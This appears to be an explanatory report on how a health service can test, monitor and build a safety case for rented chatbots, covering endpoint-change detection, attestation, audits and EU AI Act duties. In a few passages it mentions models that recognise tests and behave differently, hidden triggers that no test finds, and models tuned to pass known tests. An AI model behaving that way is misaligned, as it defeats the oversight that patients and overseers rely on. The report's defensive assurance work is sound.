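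4. Count the replies that still score above 3, and report a substitution if there are too many. The limit was between five and eight replies, depending on the model and the type of request.

If another model wrote a tenth of the replies, about 20 of the 200 could stand out in the last step. At that level of substitution, the test's median detection rate was 99% across 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The false alarm rate was below 7% at all 26 honest endpoints. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any substitution at that level in the main comparison.

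API-TAIL is weak at detecting substitutes that are closely related to the original model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the host and the length of the replies. With short replies, the test missed models quantized to 4 bits almost every time. It also usually flagged one supplier that openly adds its own instructions to every request, which changes the model's behaviour but does not substitute another model.

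| Test | Requests to the hosted model | Detection rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked models | About 5% if only a fifth of replies come from a quantized model |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all levels of mixing | 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Median of 99% if another model writes a tenth of replies | As low as zero for the model's previous release |

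The last two tests need the model's weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter test that also needs them. It checks replies against a reference model that uses the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. The health service can't use any of these three tests on its general assistant, because the supplier has never published the weights.

### Using the chatbot's own past as the reference

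Gao and colleagues' test needs only a service's replies, and they point out that these can be compared with replies from the same service at an earlier time. The health service can therefore save a set of the assistant's replies as a baseline and compare later ones with it. This can show whether the assistant still behaves as it did when the health service tested it, which matters more for the test evidence than which model the supplier is running or whether it was ever the advertised one. The comparison can't establish either of those.

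*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with the baseline. It accumulates evidence across comparisons, so it can eventually raise an alarm about a change too small for any single comparison to establish. In trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and a change in the software running the model, each at the next comparison. It took 18 comparisons to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

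A cheaper method is to find questions for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the model's reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call these border inputs. At temperature zero, a model nearly always starts with the most likely word, but on a border input it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then starts with the same word every time.

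To find border inputs, they sent each candidate input three times and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then saved 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and sent each input three more times at every check. If an unchanged model is equally likely to reply with either of two words, it has a 1/4 chance of giving the same word all three times. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000, so it would be strong evidence that the model had changed.

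Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They used this method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't work if the supplier hides the first words the model produces, as happens with some models that reason before they answer. It works best if the customer can set the temperature. A rented assistant may not have that setting, in which case the health service would need a method that compares whole replies.

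A baseline also has to come from a stable service. Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several companies that host it. The copy run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, but DeepInfra's copy triggered an alarm at nearly every comparison in November 2025. An integrator can't usefully monitor a service like that for changes, and should hesitate to rely on old test results for it.

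### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A statistical test can detect a difference without showing whether it is dangerous. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged one hosted model every time because its replies lacked a leading space. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

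Differences in wording are only moderately related to differences in quality. Gao and colleagues compared hosted models on programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. The distance between two models' replies accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Some pairs of models were far apart mainly because they gave different wrong answers.

General tests can also miss a dangerous change if it is narrow. If the supplier adds a filter that blocks questions about overdoses, a patient who has taken too many tablets would get a refusal, but the assistant would still continue Wikipedia passages and respond to the letter "x" as before. The health service therefore needs safety questions that detect particular kinds of harm, as well as general questions that detect changes.

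### A monitoring plan for the health service

The service should save its baseline for the general assistant during the main round of testing, so that the baseline and the test results come from the same version. It could choose 25 ordinary questions in patients' own words and save ten replies to each. Every night, a program would send each question ten more times, for a total of 250 requests, and compare the new replies with the saved ones.

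The threshold determines how many false alarms the test raises and how long it takes to catch a real change. The table is based on three assumptions: the test catches 77% of changes at a 5% threshold (the median in Gao and colleagues' trials), its results follow a bell curve, and separate runs are independent.

| When to raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a change on the first night | Average nights to catch it |
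|---|---|---|---|
| One run below 5% | 18 | 77% | 1.3 |
| One run below 1% | 3.7 | 53% | 1.9 |
| One run below 0.1% | 0.4 | 24% | 4.1 |
| One run below 5%, then a repeat below 5% | 0.9 | 60% | 1.7 |

The best of these rules is to repeat a suspicious run straight away. It gives about one false alarm a year and still catches most changes within two nights. Each night of delay matters because the health service's website handles about 3,300 conversations a day.

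The real rates will differ from those in the table. Every run uses the same saved replies, so an unrepresentative baseline would cause false alarms night after night. The repeat should use a second, separately saved baseline. The service should also run the program for a month without acting on its alarms to learn how much the assistant normally varies.

The program would also ask 100 safety questions a night, once each, on subjects such as overdoses, chest pain and medicines in pregnancy. Clinicians would write down in advance what an acceptable answer must include. Suppose the assistant normally fails one in 1,000 of these questions. It would then fail at least once on about 35 nights a year, but twice or more in one night only about twice a year. It is therefore reasonable to stop the assistant after two failures in a night. If a change raised the failure rate to 5%, this rule would have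 a 96% chance of catching it on the first night. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 26%, and detection would take about four nights on average.

The automated judge has to be very accurate for this rule to work. If it wrongly failed one good answer in 200, it would stop the assistant on about 44 nights a year. A second judge, or the nurse on duty, should confirm each failure before it counts.

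The service can then fix its responses in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two confirmed safety failures in one night | Switch to the fallback immediately |
| A change alarm but no safety failures | Limit the assistant to low-risk subjects such as parking, ask the supplier what changed, and begin testing again |
| The supplier announces a change but there is no alarm | Respond as to a change alarm |
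| Requests fail, or the supplier withdraws the service | Switch to the fallback and start work on a replacement |

A change alarm warrants a strong response because a changed assistant must restart its count of passes. Until the new version has passed, the health service has little evidence about how often it fails on anything except the 100 safety questions. The service should save a new baseline only after that version passes. Stability Monitor starts a new baseline automatically after each change, which helps keep a history of changes. But if the health service did the same, it could end up comparing one untested version with another.

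The other two bots are easier to monitor. For the medicines bot, the service can save several hundred questions from patients, with the pharmacist-approved reply the bot gave to each, and resend the questions every night. If any reply differs, something has changed, either at the supplier or in the pharmacists' own phrases, and a pharmacist can judge whether the new reply is worse.

The booking bot runs on the service's own server, so the service can calculate a hash of the bot's files. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. An unchanged hash is much stronger evidence that the bot hasn't changed than any comparison of replies, though it doesn't cover the server's clock, its operating system or the appointments database.

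### Pinned versions and change notices

Many suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a particular release by its full name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the newest one. Pinning prevents routine upgrades from reaching the health service unexpectedly, so the service should use it wherever a supplier offers it. However, Chauvin and colleagues point out in their study of log probabilities that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same. They rely on the supplier's promise, which may cover the model but not the filters, the standing instructions or the hardware. The service can use the nightly comparison to check whether the supplier is keeping that promise.

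A change notice is good evidence that something changed and can explain what, but the absence of a notice is weak evidence that nothing did. The supplier may not know about a fault, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, or may not think a hardware change worth announcing. The health service should name one person to receive and read the notices and record the date each change takes effect, so that staff can match it with any alarms.

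### What hardware attestation proves

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably detects substitution by a determined supplier. The most robust alternative they discuss is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area inside a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware can measure the software and model weights loaded into this area, typically by computing a hash, and sign the result with a key that its manufacturer controls.

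Attestation doesn't require the supplier to reveal its weights. If today's hash matches the one recorded when the health service tested the assistant, the same weights are loaded. The nightly comparison can show this only statistically, and attestation would also catch changes too small for any test of replies to find. The service would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and design instead of the supplier's word.

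The guarantee covers only what was measured. A filter, a set of standing instructions or a document library outside the protected area could change without affecting the hash. The health service also needs proof that each reply came from the attested machine and not from a cheaper one beside it. Attestation provides no evidence about quality, so a model that gives dangerous advice can have a valid attestation.

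The protection appears to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one processor with and without it. When the machine handled 64 requests at once, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second, and its first word took 79 milliseconds to appear instead of 68. The main obstacle is that suppliers have to install the right equipment and agree to offer attestation. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply would avoid having to trust hardware, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model of 13 billion parameters, which is too long for a patient waiting for a reply.

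### When a component retires

A retirement schedule gives the date after which a supplier will no longer run a version. It shows only what the supplier intends, but the integrator can use it to plan. If one nurse needs ten weeks to judge the tests for a replacement, three months' notice leaves almost no time to choose the replacement first, or to try another if it fails. The health service should therefore start looking for a successor as soon as it adopts a component, and add more judges if the notice period is short.

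The most important task before retirement is to record the old component's behaviour, because nobody can test it afterwards. The service should send the old assistant its full set of test questions and keep the replies with the judges' decisions. Staff can then compare the successor's answers with these replies and concentrate on those that differ. A different answer may be an improvement, but staff should examine any question that the old assistant always got right and the new one gets wrong, even if the overall failure rate has fallen. The service should also export the medicines bot's intents and phrases, as LUIS customers could, and test the retrained bot as a new component.

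A staged release works only while the old version is still running to handle the other conversations, which is another reason to start early. If no successor passes before the retirement date, the fallback must take over, so the service needs to know whether its nurses and telephone lines could handle the extra questions for several weeks.

When the old component is retired, the integrator should close its accounts and cancel its permissions. A retired booking bot that still has access to the appointments system can keep changing appointments if a forgotten web page sends it messages, and by then nobody will be reading its log.

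## Building a safety case around a closed component

The health service now has wrapper rules, test results and a monitoring plan, and must decide whether they are enough to let patients use the chat box. Engineers in industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making justify such decisions with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that a safety case is a defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular context.

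The basic parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and argument. For example, "Patients see a reply about medicines only if a pharmacist has approved it" is a claim. The test results for the wrapper that checks those replies are evidence, and the argument is the reasoning for why those results justify the claim.

The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to neglect. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a measurement from the more useful claim drawn from it. "The assistant passed 4,603 test conversations" is a measurement. The health service wants to claim that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations next month will contain dangerous advice. That follows only if the tests resembled next month's conversations, the judge noticed bad answers, the assistant hasn't changed, and it behaves the same way outside tests. Each condition is a further claim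 that needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to record every doubt about the argument, then either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Their record is mixed, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 drew attention to the risk that a safety case becomes mere paperwork. Critics add that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Writing one has a more modest practical benefit for an integrator, because it shows which claims are unsupported.

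### Starting from possible harm

The health service can begin without any access to the chatbots' internals, by listing the ways in which a conversation could hurt somebody. Chemical engineers do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group works through a list of prompts. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give four of them, which the service could apply as follows:

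| Prompt | What could happen in the chat box |
|---|---|
| Omission | A patient describes chest pain and no reply tells them to call for help |
| Commission | The assistant suggests a dose when nobody asked for one |
| Too much | The wrapper sends a patient's whole medical history to an outside supplier |
| Other than | The medicines bot gives an approved reply about the wrong medicine |

Bloomfield and Rushby regard this early work as more important than checking the finished software, and easier to get wrong. They report that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have all come from mistakes in the safety requirements, and none from software that failed to meet them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

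That is encouraging for an integrator, whose clinicians know far more about patients than any supplier does. But aircraft makers have this record partly because they review and test their code thoroughly. The health service can't do that with a rented chatbot, so it shouldn't assume that good requirements will be enough.

### A first version of the case

Suppose the service plans to let the general assistant answer patients' questions in its own words, including questions about symptoms. The top claim is that the assistant is safe enough for this use. The table lists the main claims beneath it and shows whether each is supported by the service's own evidence, only by the supplier's word, or by nothing.

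| Claim | Support | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have identified the main ways a reply could harm a patient | Own evidence | Clinicians' hazard study, compared with past complaints |
| Fewer than one test conversation in 1,000 would contain dangerous advice | Own evidence | 4,603 conversations without a failure |
| The judge misses fewer than one in 100 bad answers | Own evidence | It caught all 459 planted ones |
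| The tests resemble current use | Own evidence | Random sample of the log, and nurses' checks of live conversations |
| The assistant hasn't changed greatly since the tests | Own evidence | Nightly comparison of replies |
| The model, filters and instructions haven't changed at all | Supplier's word | Pinned version and change notices |
| The supplier doesn't keep patients' messages or train on them | Supplier's word | Contract |
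| The training data contained no withdrawn medical advice | Nothing | The supplier discloses no details |
| No rare phrase or topic makes the assistant give dangerous advice | Nothing | Testing can't establish this |

The safety case fails regardless of the last four rows. A limit of one dangerous conversation in 1,000 still allows up to 100 a month, which is too many for advice about symptoms, and the nurses couldn't judge enough tests to support a limit of one in 100,000.

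The supplier's word still has some value, since a supplier that breaks a contract may have to pay damages. But an honest supplier can be wrong, for example if it doesn't know about a fault in its own servers. The label "supplier's word" reminds readers that nobody at the health service has checked the claim.

People who have worked on a project for a year tend to want its safety case to succeed. To counter this, McDermid and colleagues suggest that a red team (people whose job is to find weaknesses) write a rival "risk case" and that a regulator read both. The health service could ask a few nurses and a pharmacist who haven't worked on the project to write the risk case.

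### Making safety independent of the assistant

Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing a machine-learning component from outside delivers "very low confidence". They argue that if nobody can provide strong assurance for a component, another part of the system has to compensate, such as a guard that engineers can check thoroughly. Relying on adjustments to the model itself, they say, is like "the fox guarding the henhouse".

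A guard works best where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Checking whether a paragraph of free-text medical advice is right for a particular patient is about as hard as writing it, so a guard works less well there. Habli and colleagues describe a similar problem with image-recognition software in aircraft, where a monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with the software's output.

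The service can instead give the assistant a smaller job. The assistant no longer writes to patients. It reads a question and returns the number of one of 300 pages that clinicians have approved. The wrapper checks that the number is on the list and shows that page, along with the emergency number and a link to a nurse. If the assistant returns anything else, the patient gets a menu. The safety case now looks quite different:

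| Claim | Support | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patients read only text that clinicians approved | Own evidence | Staff can read and test the wrapper's code |
| The approved text is correct and current | Own evidence | A named clinician signs each page and reviews it every year |
| Every page shows the emergency number and a link to a nurse | Own evidence | Automatic check of all 300 pages |
| The assistant can't change appointments or open patient records | Own evidence | It has no account on either system |
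| A patient who gets the wrong page will still find help in time | Nothing yet | The service has to try this with patients |
| The supplier doesn't keep patients' messages or train on them | Supplier's word | Contract |

The assistant can now tell patients only what is on the approved pages, so its training data, silent changes and hidden triggers can at worst make it choose the wrong page.

A wrong page can still be dangerous. Suppose one conversation in 200, or 500 a month, concerns an urgent problem, and one in ten of those patients overlooks the emergency notice. If the service assumes the assistant always picks the wrong page for an urgent message, it would expect 50 patients a month to miss the warning. A word list on the service's own server could send messages containing "chest pain" or "can't breathe" straight to a nurse. If it catches four-fifths of urgent messages, the expected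 number falls to 10.

To get down to one, the assistant has to choose the right page for nine in ten of the urgent messages the word list misses. The service can be 99% confident of that after 44 tests without a failure, whereas a limit of one in 1,000 would take 4,603. Habli and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, where a monitor can reduce the assurance the AI component needs.

The 44 tests must use messages that the word list misses, because vague wording might cause both the list and the assistant to fail. Patients who describe an emergency vaguely may also be less likely to realise that it is one, so more than one in ten of them might ignore the notice. Only a trial with real patients would show how many ignore it.

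This kind of design takes work. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that organisations should build a wider system around a generative tool to compensate for its failures, and warns that this may be more like developing custom software than using an off-the-shelf product. A use that looked good as a prototype may prove unviable. The design also makes the assistant less useful, because an assistant that only picks pages can't answer a question that no page covers. An ordinary search box might do nearly as well on the same 300 pages, and the service should compare the two before it pays for the assistant.

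Even with the redesign, the service still has to trust the supplier with patients' messages. The wrapper can delete names and record numbers, but the assistant needs the patient's description of the problem to choose a page. Running an open-weight model on the service's own server would avoid sending the messages to a supplier.

### How medical software handles SOUP

Makers of medical devices already have a procedure for SOUP (components without proper development records). It comes from IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Even if the chat box doesn't legally count as a medical device, the service can borrow the procedure. According to Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, the manufacturer must:

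1. Plan how to integrate and test the component, and how to manage its risks.
2. State what the component has to do, how well it has to do it, and what hardware it needs.
3. Keep reviewing the faults that the component's maintainer publishes, and judge whether any of them affects safety.
4. Assess the risks again when the component changes.
5. Keep a register of all such components.

Risk management includes containing the component's failures. The manufacturer is responsible for the safety of the finished product, even though someone else wrote part of it.

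The booking bot fits this procedure fairly well. The service can require it to book the appointment the patient confirmed and to report the details correctly. Its contractor has closed, so it publishes no list of faults, but staff can compile one from complaints and from testing every combination of clinic, date and time. The bot's narrow permissions limit the harm its failures can do, and a hash of its files shows whether it has changed.

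A hosted language model complicates nearly every step of building a safety case. For example, nobody can completely check the requirement "Answer patients' questions correctly." Giving the model a smaller job also makes the requirement much easier to check, as with "Return one valid page number within three seconds."

Fault lists are even harder to provide. The maintainer of an ordinary program can report that it crashes when it opens an empty file, and users can then avoid empty files. A language model might give a wrong answer once in ten attempts, only for certain wordings, and stop doing so in the next version. Its supplier can describe general weaknesses but can't list every question the model gets wrong.

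The rule about changes works only if the manufacturer learns of them. If the supplier replaces a filter without notice, the service's register will still list the same product name even though the product has changed. Containing failures is the part of the procedure least affected by the component being closed, because a wrapper or a permission works the same way whatever the model does.

Stirbu and colleagues proposed extending the SOUP rules to machine-learning models from outside suppliers, including those that a manufacturer uses as a hosted service. The supplier's documents would have to describe the input data, the algorithm's design and its output decisions in enough detail for the manufacturer to control the risks. The manufacturer would also use the supplier's validation data, if available, to check that it had connected the model correctly. This is a sensible list of what an integrator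 needs, but the proposal offers no way to get the documents from a supplier that refuses to provide them.

Four years later, St John Lynch and colleagues found that the European and international bodies writing standards for AI in medical devices had still not started work on pre-trained models, though China had issued a standard on them in 2024. According to the paper, the device manufacturer is responsible for assessing a pre-trained model when the supplier provides too little information.

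It also reports a quiz of 44 people at a medical-device security conference in Boston. About 30% said they used pre-trained models in development, and 9% didn't know. Asked how to classify such a model, 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". St John Lynch and colleagues take this as a sign of confusion, but a model can be both, so there is probably less confusion than the quiz suggests.

If the manufacturer can't get the source data, the paper recommends testing for the worst case. For outdated advice, the health service would assume that the assistant has learned every withdrawn leaflet. For hidden triggers, the worst case is a trigger that no test will find, so the service would have to limit what the assistant can do.

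### The York approach

Habli and colleagues at the University of York offer a plan for the whole safety case, called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument. It divides the case into modules, some of which an integrator can write much more easily than others.

| Module | What it has to establish | Who has the evidence for the general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected | Mostly the health service |
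| System | The whole system is safe in the place where people use it | Mostly the health service |
| Purpose-specific model | A model built for one job meets its safety requirements | Whoever adapted the model for that job |
| General-purpose model | The model's broad abilities don't lead to unacceptable outcomes | The supplier |

For example, if the assistant makes most of its mistakes in Polish, Polish-speaking patients bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit, and the ethics module has to address this.

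For a purpose-specific model, the York researchers use a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the safety work, safety requirements, data, training, model verification, and deployment. The health service could do much of this for the general assistant, but not the data or training stages. For the medicines bot, it could also do part of the data stage, because the service's own pharmacists wrote the training phrases.

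One of the York examples shows why the missing stages matter. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can be dangerous, yet the model recommended them in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large dose changes during training, and the model's rate fell to 8%.

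An integrator with black-box access could have found the 35% by testing but could not have retrained the model. A wrapper could have blocked every sudden change, but someone would then have had to decide what dose to give instead. When the health service withholds a reply, it likewise has to decide what to provide instead.

The general-purpose module is the least developed. Habli and colleagues say research on such arguments is still at an early stage and awaits independent scrutiny. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address the integrator's problem, with clinical chatbots among their examples. They warn that the way suppliers develop general-purpose AI can be too complex for assurance methods designed around one specific use. They therefore add considerations for integrators of closed models to the BIG Argument, covering both the supplier's side and the integrator's.

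### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues distinguish upstream from downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns a model apart from any particular use, including whether it could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Downstream safety concerns a complete system in the setting where people will use it. For example, the same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home, where it touches frail people, than in a factory, where the main danger may be to maintenance staff.

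A supplier's safety case is usually an upstream one. In a scheme that McDermid and colleagues discuss, the supplier can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls prevent one, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe. Proof that a model can't help build a weapon would not show whether it gives safe advice on ibuprofen.

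The standards of success also differ. Traditional safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while in upstream tests, tens of percent of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards can succeed. That rate matters little if the assistant can only return page numbers, but a great deal if it can write anything to a child.

The car industry has tried to analyse components separately from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because one car might have a motor on each wheel while another has a single motor on the rear axle. Engineers had to consider every possible arrangement, which was harder than analysing one real car. A general-purpose chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor.

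McDermid and colleagues suggest that a supplier could still describe the general ways its model goes wrong, which an integrator would then translate into particular hazards. For instance, a supplier might report that its model tends to agree with users' mistaken assumptions. The health service would then test messages such as "I missed a tablet, so I should take two now, right?" McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to describe these failures usefully.

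### The dispute over access

Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can establish about a model without the supplier's help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that, without further assumptions, no finite set of questions can guarantee how a model will behave. Auditors who see only outputs also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

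Auditors with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as attacks on open ones. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, development methods and internal test results.

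Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Two models trained on the same data can behave very differently, so inspecting the data doesn't establish what either will do. A black-box test provides evidence about the model that people will use. Black-box testing also protects trade secrets, lets auditors try situations that haven't yet occurred, and works unchanged when the supplier replaces the model with a different design.

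The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough, and they give an example of what an auditor with only that access would miss. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who could read the system's objectives might have questioned that weighting early on.

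The results of a black-box audit can differ from how an AI system behaves in practice, either because the model recognises the test, as some now do, or because the supplier changes the model after the audit. Cen and Alur therefore overstate the reliability of these audits when they say the results are guaranteed to match.

Black-box tests are the right evidence for how often the assistant gives bad advice in ordinary use, and testing the commercial product with its filters on is an advantage because that is what patients will use. To claim that something is absent, such as withdrawn advice in the training data or a hidden trigger, the health service needs information from the supplier. Even white-box access may not reveal a well-hidden trigger.

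Cen and Alur also compare an audit with a trial, in which one side bears the burden of proof. An assistant that fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests. If the service presumed the assistant safe until tests proved otherwise, it would still presume so after those 100 passes. If it presumed the assistant unsafe, it would need 4,603 passes with no failures to be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. The service should presume the assistant unsafe until tests show otherwise, because patients are the ones harmed by a mistake.

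### Assurance levels

An integrator that can't get deeper access may be able to rely on someone who has it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves.

| Level | Usual length | Auditors' access | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice |
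| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples they examine, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

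AAL-1 auditors already have more access than most integrators, since they can switch off a model's safety filters and see the probability it assigned to each word. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until 2027 at the earliest.

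Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale of three access levels. It describes what evaluators receive but not how long they have to test, which also matters. The independent evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At AAL-3, by contrast, the lead auditor would stay for several years and review major decisions, such as new training runs and releases, as the company made them. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Auditors with that much time and access could notice problems that no customer could find through an interface.

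### What an integrator may infer from an outside review

A good review can improve the health service's safety case, but usually by making the supplier's statements more believable, not by replacing the service's own tests. Suppose auditors examine the company that supplies the general assistant. The service could draw these conclusions from their findings:

| Auditors' finding | What the health service may infer |
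|---|---|
| They found no evidence that the model can help with new kinds of cyberattack | Nothing about its medical answers |
| They repeated a sample of the supplier's tests and got the same results | The supplier's other published results are somewhat more believable |
| The model they examined is the one that customers receive | The version claim has outside evidence as of that date |
| The supplier told them that it deletes customers' messages | Nothing new, unless they checked |
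| The model sometimes invents medical facts | The assistant will probably do the same, so the service should test for it |

The fourth finding is easy to misread because a statement in an audit report may still be only the supplier's word. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the supplier tells them, while AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The service should therefore check how the auditors reached a conclusion before it changes the mark beside a claim.

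An audit's bad results also apply to the health service more reliably than its good ones. If a model invents medical facts in an auditor's test, it can do the same in the service's chat box unless something in the service's own system prevents it. If the model behaved well, that may be because the auditors asked different questions, in English, with different standing instructions. Neither result provides a failure rate for the service's patients.

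Reviews go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to lapse automatically when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. The health service can apply this rule in its safety case by recording the version and date of the review beside every claim that relies on it. If the nightly comparison suggests that the assistant has changed, the service marks those claims "supplier's word" again until somebody has checked the new version.

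## Who must supply the missing evidence, and who answers for harm

Some claims in the safety case for the health service's general assistant are supported only by the supplier's assurances, and others have no support. In the European Union, the supplier must now provide some of the missing evidence.

### What EU law makes model suppliers disclose

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Under the legal definition given in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks and can become part of other systems. The model behind the general assistant almost certainly qualifies.

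The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the supplier of such a model to give integrators documentation that provides a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and to keep it up to date. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. The supplier must also publish a summary of the training data, which would help the health service more in checking what the data covers than in detecting poisoning.

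Article 53 also requires the supplier to record how it tested the model and what it found, but the supplier has to give that record only to regulators, and only if they ask. It can withhold trade secrets from integrators. It must keep its documents up to date, but that doesn't require it to warn customers before an update, so the model can still change without their knowledge.

An integrator that thinks a supplier has broken these rules can complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) in July. The integrator has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and provide enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. A complaint is a way to enforce the Act and might lead to better documents, but it isn't a way to get compensation.

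Suppliers of free, open-source models don't have to write the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. They still have to publish the data summary. If the health service runs an open model on its own server to keep patients' messages private, it would gain the weights but might lose its right to the documentation.

### Extra duties for high-risk systems

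The Act requires more of suppliers when their product is part of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the integrator and the supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. An amendment of July 2026 extended this requirement to AI models. The Act leaves the details to the two parties, so a small integrator may have to bargain with a very large supplier. The Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

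An integrator also takes on the original provider's legal duties when it gives an existing AI system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider must then help. Since the amendment, that help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms could be enough. An integrator that ignored it would have the legal duties without the evidence needed to meet them.

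Whether the health service's chat box is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, and many medical devices that contain AI also count as high-risk. A chat box that books appointments and shows approved pages probably falls into neither category, but one that decides which patients need urgent care might fall into both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that an AI system meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency is not a safety component of a product.

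CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. The company that hosts the medicines bot might rent the matching model from another company. The health service would then have no contract with the company that has the evidence.

### Old chatbots and delayed deadlines

An old scripted chatbot may not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 111 AI systems already placed on the market*. According to the commentary site Agent Liability EU, lawmakers narrowed the definition to exclude conventional rule-based software. The booking bot only follows its script, so it probably falls outside the definition.

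The medicines bot is probably covered by the EU AI Act, because it uses a machine-learning model to match questions to replies. But that model does one narrow job, and Article 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so it gives the health service no right to information about the bot's model.

If the chat box were high-risk, Article 25's rule on written agreements would apply to any outside tool, service or component in it, whether or not it uses AI, so it could cover the booking bot. That would not help the service, because the contractor that wrote the bot has closed and can't sign an agreement.

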